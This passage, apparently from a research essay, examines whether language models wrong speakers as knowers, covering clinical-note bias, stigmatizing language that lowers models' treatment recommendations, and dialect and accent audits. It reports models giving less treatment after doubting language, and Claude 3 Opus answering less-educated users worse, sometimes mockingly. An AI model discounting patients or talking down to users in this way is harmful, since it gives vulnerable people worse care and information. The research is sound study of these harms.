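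Lee and colleagues found that "denies" and "complains" appear more often in Black patients' notes, and they argue that custom cannot explain the difference. Doctors have used these words for nearly 200 years and teach them to students, and "denies chest pain" is the customary way to write that a patient said she had none. One could therefore object that the words express no doubt, and Lee and colleagues accept that clinicians may not find them disparaging. But the racial difference remained after they accounted for the length of the notes, and they found no such difference in the use of words such as "a" and "the," which suggests that it does not come from a general difference in how doctors write.

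This reply shows that doctors use the words unevenly, but not that the words express disbelief. A doctor who asks Black patients about drug use more often will write "denies drug use" in their notes more often, even if he believes every answer. He would be treating patients unequally in what he asks them, not in how much he believes their answers. Lee and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether such language reflects what clinicians think or conveys doubt to later readers.

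Evidence from words that do suggest doubt answers the objection better. In the same notes, the odds ratio for "claims" and "believes" was 1.27, though these words were so rare that the plausible range was wide, from 1.05 to 1.54. Beach and colleagues' 2025 study focused on words of this kind. They left out quotation marks and evidentials because doctors often use both without expressing doubt. They also trained a small language model to take account of context, since "he insists he has stopped drinking" casts doubt on a patient's word, while "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" describes a demand.

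They applied the model to 13 million notes about 1.5 million patients, written between 2016 and 2023 in a health system in the mid-Atlantic United States. Following Fricker, they separated doubts about sincerity from doubts about competence. "Claims," "insists," "adamant," "malingering" and "drug seeking" cast doubt on a patient's sincerity. "Poor historian," a medical term for someone who gives a bad account of their illness, casts doubt on competence, and "good historian" supports it.

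| Language in the note | Black patients | Hispanic patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermines sincerity | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Undermines competence | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Undermines either | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Supports competence | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

The figures are odds ratios relative to white patients, so 1 means no difference. They are adjusted for age, gender, insurance, use of an interpreter, mental illness and substance use diagnoses, type of clinician and department. Before adjustment, supportive language appeared in 0.20% of notes about Black patients and 0.27% of notes about white patients, an odds ratio of 0.72. After adjustment, the ratio was 0.82.

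Clinicians questioned the sincerity of Hispanic patients less often than that of white patients, but questioned the competence of Hispanic patients more often. The combined figure for Hispanic patients, 0.99, doesn't show these opposite differences. The high rate of praise for Asian patients may reflect low expectations. Beach and colleagues suggest that clinicians may expect a poor account from patients they perceive as foreign, and so remark on a clear one.

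Terms for drug seeking were the only expressions of doubt that were less common in Black patients' notes than in other patients'. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid these terms because they know the racial stereotype. Törnberg's audit suggests something similar in language models, which showed little bias against Black names but a great deal against African American English.

The study is observational, so it has no matched pairs. Nobody checked whether the doubted patients were telling the truth, and Beach and colleagues do not accuse any individual clinician of bias. The largest gap, in competence, is the hardest to interpret, because a clinician who failed to draw out a patient's story may blame the patient and write "poor historian." That explanation fits the smaller gap in sincerity less well. Fewer than 1% of notes contained any of the doubting words, but Beach and colleagues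 believe these are a small part of the doubt doctors express, since doctors can also express it in subtler ways.

### Doubt that a model inherits

Words in clinical notes that cast doubt on a patient's account may change the output of a model that summarizes records or suggests treatments. The model may give the account less credence, which resembles testimonial injustice, or it may fail to extract the medical facts from the text, which does not.

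*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on invented notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, LLaMA 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5. For each condition, the researchers wrote a neutral note, then introduced up to 21 changes, of which seven cast doubt on the patient, seven blamed the patient and seven were derogatory. One of the doubting changes replaced "still has 10/10 pain" with "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" The researchers also varied the patient's name, age, gender and race, which produced 1,920 prompts per model for each condition.

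The models chose among four treatment plans, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. For a patient with obesity and knee pain, continuing the current plan scored 0, an MRI or a referral to a surgeon scored 50, and both scored 100. A high score means more treatment and more attention to what the patient asked for, which is not always the best care.

All nine models recommended less treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language. One such sentence was enough for a significant change, and more sentences had a larger effect. Of the three kinds of stigmatizing language, expressions of doubt lowered treatment scores the most. The effect was strongest for fibromyalgia, which has no laboratory test to support the patient's account, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were affected the most and GLM-5 the least.

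Failure to extract the facts probably doesn't explain all of this. The neutral cirrhosis note reports that the patient has been abstinent from alcohol for 18 months, and the doubting version says he "claims to have remained abstinent." Both are equally easy to read. If the second makes a model less likely to refer him for a liver transplant, the model is probably giving less weight to his word. Other changes alter the facts, as when a sickle cell patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" becomes one who "frequently overuses" it. Most of these changes involve blame or derogatory language, so it is useful to have a separate result for doubt. But one of the doubting changes also removes a sign of pain, by replacing a knee examination "limited by discomfort" with "poor effort."

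The models also filled in a questionnaire about their attitude to each patient, and every model's attitude scores fell for every condition. Blame lowered the scores more than doubt did. One item, on how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort, comes close to asking about sincerity. But the score combines it with nine others, including how much the model likes the patient, so a fall in the total could have other causes.

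A model that trusts a patient's account less because the doctor wrote "claims" may only be following the evidence, as Fricker asks of hearers. The doctor has met the patient, so the word gives a reader who has not some reason for doubt. But an honest patient is still believed less than they should be, and if the doctor chose the word out of prejudice, the model has passed that prejudice on.

A matched-pair test that varies only the patient's race, gender, age or name would not detect this disparity, because changing those details affected the models far less than changing the wording. The disparity would arise because doctors use doubting words more often in notes about Black patients. Suppose these words appear in 1.0% of notes about Black patients and 0.8% of notes about white patients, and lower a treatment score by 20 points. The average difference between the groups would be only 0.04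 points per note, but the few patients with such notes would score 20 points lower, and a disproportionate share of them would be Black.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Having the model reason more before answering reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Having it first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well. They infer that models struggle to recognize the stigmatizing language that influences them. Another possible explanation is that the stigmatizing notes leave out information that rewriting cannot restore. For example, the stigmatizing sickle cell note calls the patient "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently," where the neutral note reports eight to ten pain crises a year.

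### Reworded messages and changed gender

Patients also write to models directly, without a doctor relaying their account. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, used a model to reword patients' messages and case summaries. It added hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of" to make some patients sound uncertain, and exclamations and words such as "wow" and "really" to make others sound more colorful. It also swapped or removed the patient's gender. Four older models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, and 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians, then decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral.

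The paper concludes that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the people. Its evidence is mutual information, which measures how well a decision about the original text predicts the decision about the reworded one. This is a poor measure of stability when a model nearly always gives the same answer. If a model orders a test for every patient in both versions, its decisions never change, yet the mutual information is zero, just as it would be if the model had decided at random. The models almost always recommended tests or referrals and almost never recommended self-care, so their low scores do not show that they changed their decisions more often than the people did.

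Presentation affected people too. The students recommended self-care over 30% more often when they read GPT-4's summary of its interview with a simulated patient than when they read the original case. Gourabathina and colleagues think the summaries may have left out relevant facts. If so, the students' recommendations changed because they had less information, not because they trusted the patient less.

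Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, measured accuracy instead. They put the same three questions to five models and ten physicians, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority recommendation of three physicians on the original text. Their rewording was gentler, adding at most two hedges or intensifiers per sentence. The table shows average accuracy over the three questions and how it changed, in percentage points.

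| | Accuracy on original text | Gender swapped or removed | Colorful or uncertain tone | All changes, where physicians' majority held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | −2.2 | −5.7 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.4 | −10.9 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −10.4 | −18.5 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −2.2 | −8.2 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −15.0 | −15.4 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3.3 | −2.4 | −1.3 |

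Colorful wording lowered accuracy slightly more than uncertain wording did in the best model, GPT-4o, which was right 80% of the time with colorful wording and 82% with uncertain wording. The physicians were right 84% and 86% of the time. The drops from accuracy on the original text may be overstated, because the researchers changed the tone only of online posts and messages from cancer patients, while the accuracy on original text also covers exam questions and other cases, which may have been easier.

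The last column avoids that problem by comparing each reworded case with its own original. It includes only cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation both times, which also removes many cases where the rewording changed the medical meaning. This selection guarantees that the physicians look stable, but it does not explain why Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 13 and 14 points.

Swapping a patient's gender leaves the text as easy to read as before, so the errors after a swap are unlikely to come from a failure to extract the facts. Disbelief is not well supported as the cause either, because removing gender lowered accuracy about as much as swapping it. GPT-4o's accuracy was 88.7% after a swap and 87.8% after removal, which suggests that any rewording lowers accuracy. The swaps also changed both women into men and men into women, so the overall drop cannot show whether the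 models gave less weight to women's accounts or to men's. Researchers could find out by reporting the two directions separately.

Both explanations could also apply to the changes of tone, as could a third. As with the hedged interview answers, a model may be right to treat a symptom as less certain when the patient writes "I think." Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often increased this tendency, whereas a model that disbelieved patients would be expected to send more of them home. Qwen2.5-32B was a partial exception, since under some rewordings it more often advised self-care for patients who needed more care than that.

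### Cases retold by patients

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell each of 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient worried about money and work, and a patient who talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. An automated check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts, and three physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases found nothing missing. Twelve open models, all with 24 billion parameters or fewer, then answered a multiple-choice question about each case.

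Every model was less accurate with the patients' voices than with the clinician's prose. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinician's prose, 54.6% for the patient with money worries and 53.1% for the patient who used metaphors. Larger models were more accurate, but the gaps between the clinician's prose and the patients' voices were no smaller.

In one case, a shopkeeper has Pick's disease, a form of dementia. The clinical version records that he "denies" hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In the metaphorical version he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and 8 of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. They probably treated the phantoms as a symptom. The clinical version is also relevant to the objection from routine usage, because "denies" is on Lee and colleagues' list of doubting words, yet most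 of the models still used the patient's denial correctly.

Singh and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. The percentages below are averages across the 11 models that could carry out all of them.

| Method | Clinician's voice | Patients' voices | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Follow an instruction to ignore the patient's style | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
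| Fill in a form with the facts, then answer from it | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |
| Rewrite the account as a clinical case, then answer from it | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |

Telling a model to ignore the patient's style narrowed the gap only because the model did worse on the clinician's version. Having the same model rewrite the account and then answer without seeing the original halved the gap and improved accuracy for the patients' voices. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble reading patients' accounts, since a model that failed on an account could often succeed after restating it.

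The halving alone does not rule out disbelief. The rewriting removed the worries, the metaphors and the first person, so a model that gave patients less credence because of how they talk would also have improved. The remaining gap is more informative, because the rewritten cases were no longer in the patient's voice. They kept 96% of the facts from the clinician's version, but only 84% and 81% from the two patients' versions. In a sample of 100 cases, the models were still 2.0 points less accurate on the patients' versions after rewriting, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many facts each rewriting had kept.

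This result best separates the two explanations, and it favors the explanation that the models failed to extract the facts. However, it applies only to the part of the gap that remained after rewriting, and a model might conceivably omit a fact because it gave the patient little credence. Missing information is a weaker explanation for the rest of the gap. In 84 of the retellings by the patient with money worries, the full original case happened to follow the patient's words, and a gap of 6.8 points remained. The additional story may have distracted the models or lowered the credence they gave to everything else.

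Singh and colleagues do not claim that the patient's voice alone caused the gap. The patients' versions were in the first person and more than twice as long as the clinician's, and the model that wrote them used a setting that makes text more varied. The patients' voices are also invented, and the physicians found them less realistic than the clinical prose. Rewriting is also risky, since 34% of the rewritten patient accounts gave an age in years that the patient had not stated.

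Researchers could separate the explanations more directly by asking the model, after each account, what the patient reported and then, in a new conversation, how likely each report is to be true. If the model had misread the shopkeeper, it would answer the first question by saying that he sees phantoms. If it had understood him but given him little credence, it would answer that he reports no hallucinations, and then give a low probability that he has none.

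## When a different answer is not disbelief

Most of the models that misdiagnosed the shopkeeper who saw no phantoms had probably misread him rather than doubted him. A counterfactual gap can't distinguish these causes because it measures only whether a model's outputs differ, and they can differ for several reasons unrelated to credibility.

Suppose two people tell a chatbot that a mole has changed shape and ask whether to see a doctor. The chatbot urges the first to go this week and suggests that the second keep an eye on the mole. The model may have misread a phrase in the second person's message, or matched its casual tone with a more casual, vaguer reply. The first person may have mentioned a mother with skin cancer, which would make the more urgent advice legitimate personalization. Or the model may have inferred the second person's group from the wording, and a stereotype of that group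 may have shaped the reply.

Testimonial injustice is in question only if the stereotype explains the different answer, and even then it depends on what the stereotype is. A model that associates the group with exaggerating symptoms gives the person's report too little credence, but one that associates the group with being unable to afford a doctor may give the same advice while fully believing the report. Someone who only asks which moles are dangerous has made no claim for the model to disbelieve, though a worse answer may still wrong them.

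### Advice that shifts with earlier conversation

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether what people reveal about themselves in the way they write changes the advice they get. They used PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between chatbots and people of known age, gender and ethnicity. They placed each conversation before a fixed set of questions, so that the questions seemed to come from the same person, and recorded the answers of Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

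| Subject | What users say about themselves | Some differences in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Their symptoms | Most non-white groups got advice to see a doctor more often than white users, and older users less often than younger ones |
| Salary | Their qualifications and experience | Non-white and older users got lower figures; Llama3 gave women higher figures than men |
| Government benefits | Facts that determine eligibility | Both models told women less often than men that they were eligible |
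| Law | Sometimes their situation, sometimes nothing | Llama3 gave women more favorable answers than men |
| Politics | Nothing | Women and Hispanic users got more liberal answers; Black and older users got more conservative ones |

Every user asked the final question in the same words, so trouble with those words cannot explain the differences in the answers. Disbelief cannot explain the differences on political questions either. For example, a user who asks whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent has not asserted anything for the model to disbelieve.

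In the medical questions, users give testimony about their symptoms, such as having had trouble staying asleep for several days. A model that discounted non-white users' reports should have sent them to a doctor less often, but these models mostly sent them more often. The results for older users fit disbelief better, but they could also mean that the models treated poor sleep as normal in old age. That would not be legitimate personalization, because a doctor had checked that the right advice did not depend on who was asking. The salary results are also ambiguous. A lower figure could mean that the model gave less weight to an applicant's stated experience, or that it accepted the experience but associated the applicant's group with lower pay.

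In some subjects, the models' answers differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. For medicine and law, even a slight influence could produce this result, because the researchers had chosen the questions on which each model was most uncertain. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. Most of the Black participants were also from Africa, so the comparison of Black and white users is partly a comparison of people from different continents.

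Style may not be the main cause, because the conversations also differed in topic. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, repeated much of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. Where groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the most distinct groups were $342 apart on average, while individual conversations could change the figure by as much as $20,000. On other subjects, the most distinct groups got different answers to at most about two questions in 50. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographic group did. In one example, the recommended salary depended mainly on whether the user had talked about job hunting or travel.

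Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess users' characteristics from the PRISM conversations. For five of seven characteristics, including ethnicity and age, it did no better than always giving the most common answer. Classifiers trained on the internal states of Llama and Gemma beat that baseline in some layers, but their accuracy was low. If a model can barely tell who belongs to a group, a stereotype of that group is unlikely to explain differences in its answers. Users may still get worse advice because of the topics that are popular in their group.

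### Worse answers for users with little schooling

Some users describe themselves to the model. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short first-person biography before each of 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, models from early 2024 that their developers have since replaced.

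Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 91.7% when the user was an American with little education, and 69.3% when the user was an Iranian with little education. GPT-4 stayed above 95% in all three cases. Claude also refused to answer less educated users with poor English almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users.

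These users testified only about themselves, and Claude seems to have believed them. If it had doubted that a user was an Iranian with little schooling, it would have had no reason to answer differently. The exam question that followed was about a fact the user had not asserted. The harm is an unequal share of information, which Kay and colleagues call hermeneutical access injustice and Fricker treats as a distributive injustice.

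The refusals are a partial exception. Claude declined to discuss nuclear power, weapons and several other topics with some less educated users from Iran or Russia, which suggests suspicion about what they would do with the information. As with the jokes that models judged malicious, the suspicion is about the person's intentions, not about whether they are lying.

Some of the wrong answers may come from imitation rather than disbelief. The prompt contained only a first-person biography and a question, which a model could take as an invitation to answer as the person described. Some of Claude's replies do read like a performance, including an insulting one with a stage direction about "simple, broken English."

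The wording of a particular biography can also affect a model's answers, apart from the traits it was meant to vary. Llama 3-8B answered 88.7% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 66.0% with the less educated Iranian's, and 67.4% with one biography of a highly educated American. With six other biographies of highly educated users, two of them American, it scored above 89%. On the misconception questions, the less educated Iranian's biography raised its accuracy from 44% to 50%. A researcher who compared only the Iranian's science score with the score for no biography might have attributed the whole drop to nationality and schooling, when something else in the text may have caused much of it.

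### Misunderstanding and talking down

When a user writes in dialect, a model may give a wrong answer because it misunderstood the question, or a simplified answer because it is talking down to the user. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) recorded both problems in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*. They used a language model to convert 2,850 exam questions and 1,333 logic puzzles from Standard American English (SAE) into African American English (AAE), then gave both versions to seven models, all now old. Every model was less accurate on the AAE versions. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85% to 71% in social science, but only from 64% to 62% on the logic puzzles.

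The drop on the African American English (AAE) questions is not a credibility deficit, because an exam question is not testimony. Part of the drop may come from the conversion to AAE. When the researchers converted the questions back to Standard American English, they measured 93.7% agreement in meaning with the originals, so the meaning of some questions may have changed slightly in AAE.

The models also explained their answers to AAE questions in simpler language. The researchers measured this on a reading-ease scale from 0 to 100, where shorter words and sentences score higher. They then tried several instructions to reduce both differences. The table shows the differences that remained between GPT-4's results for SAE and AAE.

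| Instruction | Accuracy gap (points) | Reading-ease gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| Recognize the dialect | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Attend to readability | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Several instructions combined | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Telling GPT-4 to recognize the dialect removed about a third of the accuracy gap but left the explanations almost as simple as before. Telling it to attend to readability made the explanations less simple but barely changed the accuracy gap. The two problems therefore seem to be largely separate, and misunderstanding probably accounts for some of the errors. The simpler explanations could reflect a low opinion of the user, or an adaptation to informal language that some users would welcome. Researchers could test this by asking equally informal questions in SAE, and by asking AAE speakers whether they find the explanations condescending.

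With speech, researchers can vary the accent without changing the words. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to record 40 questions in six English accents, in male and female voices, with and without hesitations. Three models that process audio directly responded to all 960 recordings, and another model judged the answers without information about the speaker.

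The researchers first had the three models transcribe the speech. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni got 6% to 9% of the words wrong in every accent and made the fewest errors on the Eastern European one. Yet across the three models, Eastern European speakers tended to get the least helpful answers, which won 142 head-to-head comparisons and lost 192. These answers were not noticeably less polite, since 88% of the respectfulness comparisons ended in ties. The answers that the judge rated unhelpful were mostly short and generic.

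Results from the third model, LFM2-Audio, make it harder to rule out both misunderstanding and condescension. Its transcription error rate was 57% for the Eastern European accent and 15% for the southern British one, partly because it sometimes answered a question instead of transcribing it. It also had the widest gap in helpfulness, 0.59 points on a five-point scale, between the same two accents. Helpfulness varied by only 0.14 points across accents in Qwen3-Omni, which transcribed best. Eighteen human raters found answers to the Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than answers to the mainstream American one. But they judged answers from all three models together, so LFM2-Audio's failures may account for part of that result.

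A stereotype could explain the difference, but the evidence for that is weak. When asked to name the speaker's accent, the models were right 19% of the time, barely above the 17% expected by chance, and they nearly always guessed mainstream American. Each combination of accent and gender also had only one speaker, so something else about that person's voice could have caused the difference.

### Whether different cues agree

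If a test measures how a model treats a racial group, it should give much the same result however the prompt signals the group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues checked this with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). In each prompt, a user asks for medical, salary or legal advice that should not depend on race or gender. A first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement signals that the user is Black or white. For a fourth cue, they rewrote the question in African American English (AAE) and compared it with the Standard American English (SAE) original. They tested GPT-5.2, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B on all three kinds of advice, giving nine combinations of model and task, or "cells."

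In eight of the nine cells, at least one cue showed Black users getting more "yes" answers or higher salaries than white users, while at least one showed the reverse, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Tonneau and colleagues then took the most common conclusion in each cell as a reference. A single-cue study would have disagreed with this reference 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. They say that such a study would get the direction of the difference wrong, but their count also includes cues that showed no difference where most cues showed one, or vice versa.

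The type of cue mattered more than the group. For every prompt, the researchers computed how far each cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue. These shifts correlated at 0.98 between Black and white users with the same type of cue, but at 0.66 within the same group across different types of cue. The shifts from AAE correlated least with those from the other cues, at 0.49.

Most of the differences between groups were small. The ratio of Black to white outcomes stayed between 0.92 and 1.08 for every cue in every cell. With this many prompts, a difference of 1% can be statistically significant, and its direction can easily change from one cue to the next. These reversals are a strong reason not to generalize from one cue, but they are not evidence of large harms in either direction.

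Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with six cues and seven models, though they did not test dialect. Results from different cues were highly correlated overall but could lead to different findings about bias. Very explicit cues produced larger differences between groups than subtler ones.

### Reading level and inferred race

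To find out why AAE changes the answers, Tonneau and colleagues considered each prompt's reading level and the race the model inferred from it. They computed the reading level, expressed as a school grade, from the length of the prompt's words and sentences, and found the inferred race by separately asking the model to guess. They then ran a regression on the AAE prompts alone to estimate how the answer varies with each property when the other stays fixed.

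Reading level had a significant effect in eight of the nine cells. Inferred race had a significant effect in three of the six cells where the researchers could estimate it. They couldn't estimate it in the other three because OLMo2 almost never guessed that an AAE writer was Black. When LLaMA-3.1 guessed that the user was Black, it recommended seeing a doctor 6 percentage points more often and suggested salaries about $11,000 lower. When GPT-5.2 made the same guess, it suggested salaries about $6,200 higher.

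The effect of AAE may therefore combine a reaction to the form of the language with a reaction to the inferred race. But each question appeared only once in AAE, so the regression compares different questions. Questions about different jobs vary in reading level and salary regardless of dialect, and LLaMA-3.1 may have guessed "Black" more often for jobs or cities with lower pay. The paper's main regression avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same question, but it combines all the cues. In that regression, reading level was significant in all nine cells and inferred race in seven.

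OLMo2's results are the clearest sign that dialect can affect a model's answers without a racial inference. The model never classed an AAE writer as Black, but its answers to AAE prompts differed by up to 8% from its answers to the same prompts in SAE.

*Dialect vs Demographics* compares the effects of dialect and stated identity on the same task. The user gives the model the opening of a Wikipedia sentence on a subject such as politics or religion and asks for one sentence that completes it. In one version the user says he is a Black sales executive, and in another he writes the instruction in African American English (AAE). A stated Black identity raised Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with a stated white identity, while AAE brought refusals close to zero. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused.

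The drop in refusals with AAE, which the paper calls a "dialect jailbreak," probably comes mostly from leaving out the biography rather than adding the dialect. About 98% of the refusals were soft ones, such as asking the user for the full prompt. There were 630 of these with a stated Black identity, 116 with AAE, and 95 with a plain SAE instruction that had no identity cue. This does not explain the difference between "Black" and "white" prompts, which only that one word can have caused. But the only testimony these users gave was their identity and job. A model that asks for the full prompt has probably taken the unfinished sentence for an incomplete request, which is not the same as doubting the user.

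### Designing an audit

Matched pairs can easily differ in unintended ways. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined the paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. The crowdworkers who translated the AAE tweets into SAE had instructions to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons. They also removed swearing, against their instructions, and in more than 10% of pairs the AAE tweet contained more swear words. Models may therefore have reacted partly to informality and profanity. Kondapally and colleagues used the same tweets, so their study has the same problem. These differences cannot explain the whole effect, since Hofmann and colleagues found that single features of AAE grammar were enough to trigger the stereotypes.

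Researchers can estimate the effect of such differences with non-dialect control text that is equally hard for the model. Bui and colleagues used a partial version of this control when they garbled standard German. Suppose a model gives tenants' complaints an average credence of 0.76 in SAE and 0.62 in AAE. The researchers add typos and awkward phrasing to the SAE complaints until the model makes as many mistakes about their contents as it does with the AAE ones. If the average credence for the altered complaints is 0.70, difficulty could explain 0.06 of the 0.14 gap, leaving 0.08 unexplained.

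An audit also needs a comprehension check, like the one suggested for patients' accounts. Harvey and colleagues show why in their test of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. When a question lacked the verb "is," as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus failed 69% of the time, usually by searching for other products, compared with 6% when the verb was included. Leaving out this verb is a regular feature of African American English and Singaporean English, so speakers of both get worse service. But the customer had asked a question and made no claim that could be disbelieved, so the remedy is to train Rufus on the grammar rather than to correct a bias against the speaker.

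After a comprehension check, researchers can compare credence using only the accounts that the model understood. They should also report how many accounts they excluded from each group. Otherwise, a model that misreads half of one group's accounts could look fair.

Auditors should signal each group with several cues and, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, report the result for each cue instead of a single average. It also helps to check beforehand what else a cue changes. In that study, for example, adding an earlier conversation lengthened the prompts from an average of 42 words to between 180 and 290. A stated label changes little else, but people seldom tell a chatbot their race. An audit therefore needs labels to isolate the effect of the group, and natural cues to show what users are likely to experience.

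The prompts should resemble what people type. Harvey and colleagues took theirs from questions that Amazon suggested or shoppers asked. For dialect, they prefer text written by its speakers, followed by text from a conversion tool built on linguists' data. They advise against using language models to write dialect, because the models tend to exaggerate its features. Zhou and colleagues and Tonneau and colleagues both used language models to write dialect, although in the later study a native speaker checked every phrase and corrected two of the 546.

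To test for testimonial injustice, a realistic prompt must also contain a claim that the model has some reason to accept or doubt. A question about washing a jacket doesn't contain one, but a refund request from a customer who writes that the jacket arrived torn does. A chatbot might approve the refund at once or ask for a photograph first. Researchers could send the same request with different identity cues and record how often the chatbot asks each group for proof.

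## What it would mean for a model to lack a concept

When the investigator asked Carmita Wood why she had left her job, she could not say exactly what was wrong, and Fricker attributed this to a gap in people's shared concepts. Other philosophers describe people who have the right concept but whose hearers ignore it, or whose hearers know the concept but fail to apply it because a misleading one interferes. This difference matters for language models because training data taken from much of the web usually includes the words a group uses for its own experience. A test of a model's vocabulary may therefore reveal no gap, even if the model's answers never use those words.

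### Where understanding breaks down

On Fricker's account, someone measuring hermeneutical injustice should look for a missing concept and ask who lacks it. *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance* (Fricker, 2016) describes a range of cases. Wood is at one end because, in Fricker's telling, she could not make full sense of her treatment even to herself. Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love* who is stalked by a religious fanatic, is at the other. He understands his situation and could explain it to almost anyone except the police, whose form has no box for it. The cases in between involve communities with well-developed concepts that outsiders do not share. For example, a trans woman may struggle to explain her experience to someone outside the trans community who lacks those concepts.

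Fricker's shared pool holds only the meanings that nearly everyone can use and expect others to understand. A model's training text is much broader and may include a support group's forum, an activist's newsletter and an anthropologist's notes, so a model can learn a concept that most people have never heard of. If such a model had existed when only feminists spoke of "sexual harassment," it could have given the term to a woman who had never met any of them, or to the investigator.

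In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), Gaile Pohlhaus faults hearers for "willful hermeneutical ignorance," in which people in dominant positions refuse to acknowledge concepts that marginalized people have developed from their own experience. Kristie Dotson calls the resulting wrong contributory injustice. Falbo's *Hermeneutical Injustice* (2022) summarizes it as hearers choosing prejudiced concepts when they could have used more accurate ones from a marginalized community.

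Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, asks to whom an experience is unintelligible, since people who have shared it may understand at once what others do not. Some hearers pay no attention, and others impose their own interpretation, as when a woman tries to convey that she feels sexually harassed and people treat it as an overreaction to "harmless flirting." A researcher testing for what Pohlhaus, Dotson and Medina describe should start with a speaker who already has the concept and see what the hearer does with that concept.

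The word "willful" fits a model badly. A model has no social position to protect, and it may leave out a concept merely because other words are more probable. The speaker can lose just as much whether or not the omission is willful, so researchers can measure whether a model uses the speaker's concept without claiming that it refuses to.

Falbo argues that hermeneutical injustice can occur even when everybody has the relevant concept. Brock Turner, a student swimmer at Stanford, sexually assaulted Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. Miller knew what had happened to her, and other people understood the accusation. Yet Turner's father wrote to the judge at length about his son's swimming and schoolwork, a friend wrote that he was not a monster, and the judge sentenced him to six months in jail. Falbo argues that people failed to apply the concept "rapist" to Turner, although it fit him,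 because they saw him as a "golden boy" and pictured rapists as creepy strangers. Falbo calls this positive hermeneutical injustice because a distorting concept is present, and calls Wood's case negative because a needed concept is absent.

Outsiders can also adopt a group's word and lose its meaning. *Concepts and Contexts* (Drury, 2024) gives the example of "trans woman," which some people use as though it referred to a purely sexual being. These people use the term fluently, and a model that learned from them might too. Knowing the word is therefore weak evidence of having the concept unless a researcher also checks what conclusions the person or model draws from it.

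### Language modeling bias

Some language technology lacks concepts outright. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) describes databases that connect words across hundreds of languages through English word meanings. Swahili and Japanese have separate words for cooked and uncooked rice, where English has only "rice." A database limited to English meanings links all these words to one another, so it may give the Japanese word for cooked rice as a translation of the Swahili word for uncooked rice. Adding more Swahili words would not help, because the database has nowhere to record the distinction.

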